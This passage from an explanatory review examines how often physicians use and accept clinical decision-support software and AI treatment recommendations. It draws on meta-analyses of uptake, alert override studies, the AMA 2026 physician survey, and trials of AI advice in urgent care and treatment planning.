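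The experiment had no version without the program, so it doesn't contradict the finding that consulting a computer lowers a physician's standing. Participants may have cared more about getting the test than about the program, since they were more satisfied when the program recommended an invasive test. Still, a physician may find it harder to choose the third-ranked treatment once the patient has seen the list. Concern for reputation could therefore discourage physicians from opening a list but encourage them to follow one that the patient has already seen. Mock jurors likewise tended to rate a physician more favourably for following a system's advice.

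In nearly all the rating experiments, participants judge physicians they do not know. A participant who knows only a few facts about a physician may give the use of AI more weight than a colleague of ten years would. Shaffer suggested a similar limit to her own research, saying that people might trust a physician more in person, with a white coat and medical degrees on the wall. Schaffernak and colleagues set their cases in unfamiliar clinics so that participants would not think of their own doctors. In the focus groups, patients who had known their physicians for years said that this relationship mattered more than the physician's tools. The penalty for using AI may therefore be greatest for physicians whom few people know, such as a newly appointed specialist who still has to win colleagues' referrals.

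## How widely physicians use treatment recommendations

Surveys can undercount the physicians who use decision-support software, because those who hide it from colleagues may not admit to using it in a survey. Computer logs are more reliable, but they usually show only that somebody opened the advice. In published trials, clinicians used decision support at about a third of opportunities, and decision support raised the share of patients who received recommended care by about six percentage points. Most of those trials took place before language models became common. American physicians now use AI far more than they did in 2023, although mainly to summarise research and write notes.

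### Four measures that can disagree

Suppose that 100 physicians each have 100 visits at which a program could recommend a treatment.

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who opened the program at least once | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Visits at which they opened it | 2,600 of 10,000 | 26% |
| Recommendations they acted on after opening it | 1,300 of 2,600 | 50% |
| Visits at which it changed the treatment | 300 of 10,000 | 3% |

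The last result is low because at 1,000 of the 1,300 visits, the physician would have chosen the recommended treatment anyway. The company that sells the program could therefore truthfully advertise that 80% of physicians use it, even though it changes the treatment at only 3% of visits. Researchers can calculate the first three results from computer logs, but for the fourth they need to compare these visits with similar ones where physicians didn't have the program. The fourth result still doesn't show whether the new treatments were better.

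In the community clinics that had CV Wizard, staff used its list of treatment recommendations at about a fifth of eligible visits, but they used it at least once for about three-fifths of patients.

### How often clinicians use the systems they have

*Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) combined 55 studies of systems that clinicians were free to ignore. The studies covered about 3,600 clinicians and 374,000 patients, mostly in outpatient clinics. Average uptake was 34.2% (95% confidence interval, 23.2% to 47.1%), but this average combines three ways of counting uptake.

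| What the researchers counted | Average uptake | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single events, such as alerts that clinicians responded to | 26.1% | 8.2% to 58.3% |
| Patients or visits for which clinicians used the system | 32.9% | 22.7% to 45.1% |
| Clinicians who used the system at least once | 65.6% | 43.6% to 82.4% |

The measure in the second row is closest to the definition of use for CV Wizard. The figure in the third row is twice as high because a clinician who tried a system once and gave up counts as much as one who used it daily. Even so, about a third of clinicians never tried the system.

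Uptake varied so much between studies that the average is a poor predictor for any one system. The average also comes from only 55 of the 443 studies that otherwise qualified, because the rest did not report uptake. Kouri and colleagues suspect that true uptake is even lower, since researchers may be more willing to publish high figures. That is plausible, but researchers also have a reason to publish low ones, because low use can explain a disappointing trial result, as it partly did for CV Wizard.

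Kouri and colleagues then tested whether 52 features of the systems and their introduction were associated with higher uptake, and two stood out. The first was whether the developers had formally checked that the patient data the system needed were available and of good quality. The review estimated that if uptake were 25% without this check, it would be about 53% with it. Missing data make advice less accurate and leave the clinician to type in the rest, which was one of MYCIN's problems. The second was whether the project also dealt with other obstacles to the recommended care, such as the price of a drug, since a physician has little reason to open a list of drugs that the patient can't afford.

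These results are exploratory because the researchers tested many features on only 58 groups, and only seven of those groups had a plan for other obstacles. No feature of the advice or the screen design clearly predicted uptake. The quality of advice may still matter, because a physician has to open a system before judging what it recommends. Kouri and colleagues similarly distinguish between choosing to use a system and choosing to follow its advice.

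Good design may not be enough to get physicians to use a decision-support system. Arts, Medlock and colleagues designed a program for Dutch general practices to be unobtrusive and quick to respond, but *Acceptance and barriers pertaining to a general practice decision support system* (2018) reports that physicians made little use of it.

### How much the systems change care

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials with 1.2 million patients. Most of the trials randomly assigned clinicians or clinics to have a system or continue usual care. The share of patients who received the recommended care was 5.8 percentage points higher with a system (95% confidence interval, 4.0 to 7.6). For prescribing, the kind of care closest to a treatment recommendation, the gain was 4.4 points.

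Patients' health improved much less than their care did. In the 30 trials that reported how many patients reached a clinical goal, such as controlled blood pressure, the median gain was 0.3 percentage points. In a quarter of these trials, patients did worse by at least 0.7 points with the system. For every 1,000 patients, about 58 more received the recommended care and about three more reached a goal. These two figures come from different sets of trials, so the gap between them doesn't measure how often the recommended care failed. But a prescription can easily fall short of the goal, because the patient may not take the drug or may need a second one.

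Low use may partly explain the small effect on care. If a system changes care only when clinicians use it, and clinicians in these trials used theirs at 34% of opportunities, an overall gain of 5.8 points would mean a gain of about 17 points where they used it. This estimate is rough because the two reviews cover different trials and because, as Kouri and colleagues note, a system might also work as a general reminder, affecting care at visits where nobody opens it.

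In the most successful quarter of trials, decision-support systems increased recommended care by 10 to 62 percentage points. Gains were 4.4 points larger when physicians could carry out the recommendation within the system, as Kaiser Permanente's oncologists can. They were 4.8 points larger when physicians had to give a reason for departing from the advice, though some may have complied only to avoid typing one. Neither feature explains why the most successful systems did so well, and Kwan and colleagues could not identify what does.

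### Why alert overrides are a poor guide to ranked treatments

Writers who argue that physicians reject computer advice often cite override rates for medication alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. In most of the studies, reviewers such as pharmacists also judged whether the overrides were appropriate.

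| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's recorded allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |

Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, but each research team wrote its own criteria, and the hospitals had different alerts. This may be why the judgements on drug interactions range from 0% to 95%.

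More recent override rates can be even higher. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in one year. The rate was almost the same, 98.5%, for alerts that warned of a life-threatening reaction. Patients triggered an average of 11 alerts each.

Physicians may be right to override most alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers read the records behind 382 medication alerts and considered 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts was probably higher overall.

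Physicians accept more alerts when a hospital removes the trivial ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices that had removed trivial alerts. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

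Acceptance also varied with whether the patient had taken a similar drug before. Clinicians accepted 63% of alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers, according to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025). They accepted 40% when the patient had already taken a painkiller of this kind and 96% when the patient had not. "Patient tolerated before" was also among the most common reasons for overriding alerts in the review by Poly and colleagues. This reason is often sensible, but a patient who has had no trouble so far can still be harmed later.

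Override rates for drug alerts are hard to apply to ranked treatment recommendations. An alert often proposes no alternative and appears after the physician has chosen a drug, whereas a ranked list can appear beforehand. "Override" also has a broader meaning in alert research. Two common reasons for overriding a drug interaction alert were "will monitor as recommended" and "will adjust dose as recommended". A physician who gives either reason keeps the drug but follows part of the advice, which would count as partial acceptance if the advice were a treatment recommendation.

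### Starting, stopping and replacing drugs

Advice to change a patient's treatment provides a closer comparison. *Evidence on interventions that target prescribing appropriateness in older adults* (Fernandes, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies in emergency departments and specialist wards for older people. In one Spanish ward, a pharmacist checked each patient's drugs against two published lists, one of drugs to stop and one of drugs to start, and agreed on recommendations with the medical team. Physicians stopped 87.0% of the drugs on the first list but started only 33.5% of the missing drugs on the second. The gap was smaller among patients discharged from an Australian emergency department, whose general practitioners followed advice to stop a drug for 83% of patients and advice to start one for 69%.

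Physicians may have good reason to hesitate before adding a drug for an old patient who already takes several. Most of this advice came from pharmacists, so physicians' reluctance to start a recommended drug is not limited to recommendations from software. A program that mainly recommends adding drugs could have a lower acceptance rate than one that mainly recommends stopping drugs, even if its advice is equally good.

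In a randomised trial from the same review, software offered emergency physicians alternatives to nine drugs that are risky for older people, and physicians could decline them if they gave a reason. With the software, 2.6% of older patients went home with a new unsuitable drug, compared with 3.9% without it. This is a useful gain for a simple program, although the figures measure prescriptions, not harm to patients. Few of the 21 studies examined how often prescribers followed the advice.

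### What an override can mean

Acceptance rates can be hard to interpret when a system gives repeated advice on a long-term illness. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program that recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that keeps many people with heart failure out of hospital. An experienced physician checks the patient's kidney function and accepts. A nurse practitioner agrees that the drug is right but has never started one, and refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts, as she does with 95% of all recommendations. The acceptance rate is two out of three, but only the experienced physician has assessed the advice.

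Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five kinds according to their cause:

- the clinician knows something about the patient that the program doesn't
- the clinician has the same facts but judges them differently
- the clinician agrees but lacks time or staff
- a local rule requires something else, such as a cardiologist's approval
- the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice

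If 35 of 50 physicians decline a recommended drug because they are unsure how to start it, a program that learns from overrides may stop recommending it, even though the advice was sound and the physicians needed training. Payment can also matter, since a clinic paid for each visit gains from a referral, whereas one paid for keeping patients healthy may lose money if the referral delays treatment.

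Singh and colleagues work for a company that runs such a program, and their paper makes an argument but reports no results. Its weakness is that clinicians don't label their overrides with a cause, so the program has to guess it. A company that too readily attributes overrides to "lack of skill" could dismiss physicians who had noticed a real fault in its advice.

### Acceptance over months and years

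Most studies measure acceptance soon after a system arrives, when clinicians are still learning to use it. *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) groups the findings of 67 hospital studies by how long each system had been running. In the first six months, clinicians often complained that they couldn't see how the system worked, lacked instructions and lost time. Between seven and twelve months, they understood it better, and some began to distrust the data behind its advice. Studies of systems in their second to fifth year often described clinicians who weighed the advice against their own judgement and rejected it when the two conflicted. After five years, clinicians had also developed ways to work around the system's limitations.

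Newton and colleagues take this as support for the theory that experience helps clinicians recognise a system's limits, which would reduce over-reliance. The evidence for this theory is weak. Hardly any study followed the same clinicians over time, so the review mostly compares different systems at different ages. Nearly half of its observations come from the first six months of use, and only a seventh from after five years. Hospitals also tend to abandon systems that fail, so those still running after five years may have been better from the start.

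Only one of the 67 studies in the review considered staff turnover, although new staff's lack of training may have contributed to CV Wizard's decline in the community clinics. Nurses typically viewed the systems more favourably than doctors did, and junior doctors viewed them more favourably than senior ones.

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI advice in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Clinicians with more years of practice seemed to gain less from the advice than those with fewer, though not consistently. Explanations could raise trust but also led some clinicians to trust wrong advice. Clinicians' existing attitudes to AI influenced whether they accepted its recommendations, whereas attitudes made no difference in the experiment with the AI Clinician's doses. Jackson and colleagues recommend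 that researchers study whether clinicians trust advice when trust is warranted, rather than simply try to increase trust.

### What American physicians used AI for in 2026

The most recent large survey of physicians is the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which 1,692 American physicians answered in January and February. In it, 72% named at least one use of AI, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The best-known result comes from the AMA's press release, which said that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. The survey report describes that 81% as "awareness or use", and the figure includes 9% who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offered.

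| Use of AI | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

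None of these uses is a ranked treatment recommendation. Summaries of standards of care come closest, because a physician may use one to look up the recommended drug for a condition, but they aren't specific to one patient. A care plan written with AI may contain treatment suggestions or only record what the physician has already decided. The survey is therefore much stronger evidence that AI has become common in American medicine than that physicians let it choose treatments.

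It also counts physicians, not decisions, so occasional users count as much as daily ones.

Physicians expected to use AI more for clinical decisions. Among those who considered it relevant to their work, 45% already used AI for diagnosis or expected to by the end of 2026, and 41% said the same about predicting health risks, gaps in care and treatment outcomes. These plans may not predict later use. *Reasons For Physicians Not Adopting Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Khairat, Marc and colleagues, 2018) reviewed a study in which 39 family physicians rated a reminder system's usefulness at 4.0 out of 7, but their intention to use it at 5.9.

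The AMA also asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions that would make them more likely to trust and adopt AI. Clear rules on liability ranked first on average, and 31% of physicians put them at the top. Monitoring of products after their release came second, and more oversight of AI medical devices by bodies such as the FDA came third. The AMA's *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* reports that increased oversight ranked first in the previous survey. The change may reflect growing worry about lawsuits as physicians use AI for more tasks, but the two surveys may not have offered the same choices.

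When asked what would help them adopt an AI tool, 88% of physicians said it was important that a trusted body had validated its safety and effectiveness, while 44% said it was important that other physicians they knew were using it. But people may underestimate how much their colleagues influence them, and the survey can't show how physicians would behave. It covered only the United States. Physicians in Europe work under different liability rules and might rank their concerns differently.

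### AI advice in virtual urgent care

Visit records can show what physicians did better than a survey can, but they don't always show whether advice influenced the physicians. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) studied 461 video visits in June and July 2024 at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic in the United States. Patients first answered about 25 questions in a chat. Software from K Health then combined the answers with the patient's record, ranked the possible diagnoses, and suggested prescriptions, tests and referrals. The software used machine-learning models and written rules rather than leaving the decision to a general chatbot.

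The physicians' decisions matched the software's at 262 visits (56.8%). The standard was strict, because the diagnosis group, drugs, doses, types of test and referrals all had to be the same. Four experienced physicians then rated the quality of both sets of decisions for every visit with a disagreement and a sample of the rest.

| Rating | Software | Treating physician |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
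| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Better than the other | 20.8% | 11.3% |

By these ratings, a physician who always deferred to the software would have improved the decision at about 21 visits in 100 and worsened it at about 11. The software was better at following guidelines and spotting signs of danger, while the physicians were better at adjusting to what patients said during the visit, which the software had no access to. Physicians therefore have reason to check the advice before departing from it, but also reason not to simply copy it.

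Several features of the study favoured the software. The raters knew which decisions came from it, K Health paid for the study, and K Health employees took part in the rating. The study covered only kinds of symptom on which the software was known to be accurate, and it excluded 133 visits at which the software withheld advice because its confidence was too low. Withholding doubtful advice is sensible, but it means that the ratings cover only cases in which the software's confidence was high enough for it to give advice.

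Physicians in the study had to scroll down to see the suggestions, and nobody knows how many did. The 56.8% figure therefore measures only concordance, not acceptance, and the other 43.2% can't be counted as overrides.

### A trial of GPT-4 for treatment planning

In a randomised trial with 92 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 produced better plans, although the researchers knew who had access. Rahdari and colleagues note that the physicians with access also spent more time on each case. That extra time could discourage use in a clinic where visits are already too short for a printed list.

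The trial compared the quality of plans, so a higher score doesn't show how many of the model's suggestions physicians accepted. They might have copied its plan, used one idea from it, or thought of something better while disputing its suggestions. An earlier trial by some of the same researchers found that access to a language model didn't significantly improve physicians' clinical reasoning. Access to a good model therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions, and the benefit may depend on the task and on how physicians use the answers.

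### Advice that physicians ask for

Many physicians who ignored earlier systems now consult chat tools without a reminder from a manager. This is not necessarily a reversal, because a physician who types a question has already decided that help would be useful. Khairat and colleagues attribute some resistance to older systems to reactance, an unpleasant feeling that one's freedom is under threat. Reactance makes people resist unsolicited advice, especially when it contradicts their first impression. None of the 14 studies in their review tested this explanation directly. If it is right, physicians should resist a chat tool less than an unrequested list, even if both recommend the same drug.

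Letting physicians choose when to consult a program can also raise the acceptance rate by itself. Suppose a program would disagree with a physician's plan for 100 patients, and she is unsure about 20 of them and confident about the other 80. She accepts the program's advice for 16 of the 20 but only 8 of the 80. If she consults it as a chat tool only when unsure, her acceptance rate is 80%. If it shows her a list for every patient, the rate is 24%, although neither she nor the advice has changed.

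Rahdari and colleagues gave 12 clinicians complex written cases and access to AI tools, and asked them to think aloud. The clinicians willingly described the cases in detail but mostly used the tools to look things up or confirm their thinking. They scanned the reply, picked out one detail that supported their view, and moved on. A physician who reads a ranked list this way may use the tool, and perhaps find it helpful, without accepting its ranking. For example, she may prescribe the third drug on the list because she already had it in mind.

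The clinicians engaged more deeply when the researchers changed how clinicians and the AI worked together. In one version, the clinician consulted the AI as a specialist by writing it a formal note, similar to a referral. In others, a diagram showed the AI's reasoning, which made it easier to compare and criticise. But the clinicians disliked statements of probability, which rankings based on expected benefit usually depend on.

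The study had only 12 participants and no real patients, so it can't show how common this way of reading is. Researchers could measure that in larger studies by recording each physician's plan before the advice appears. Neither the AMA's survey nor the urgent care study recorded these plans, so researchers can't tell whether a physician changed her mind or found her own choice on the list.
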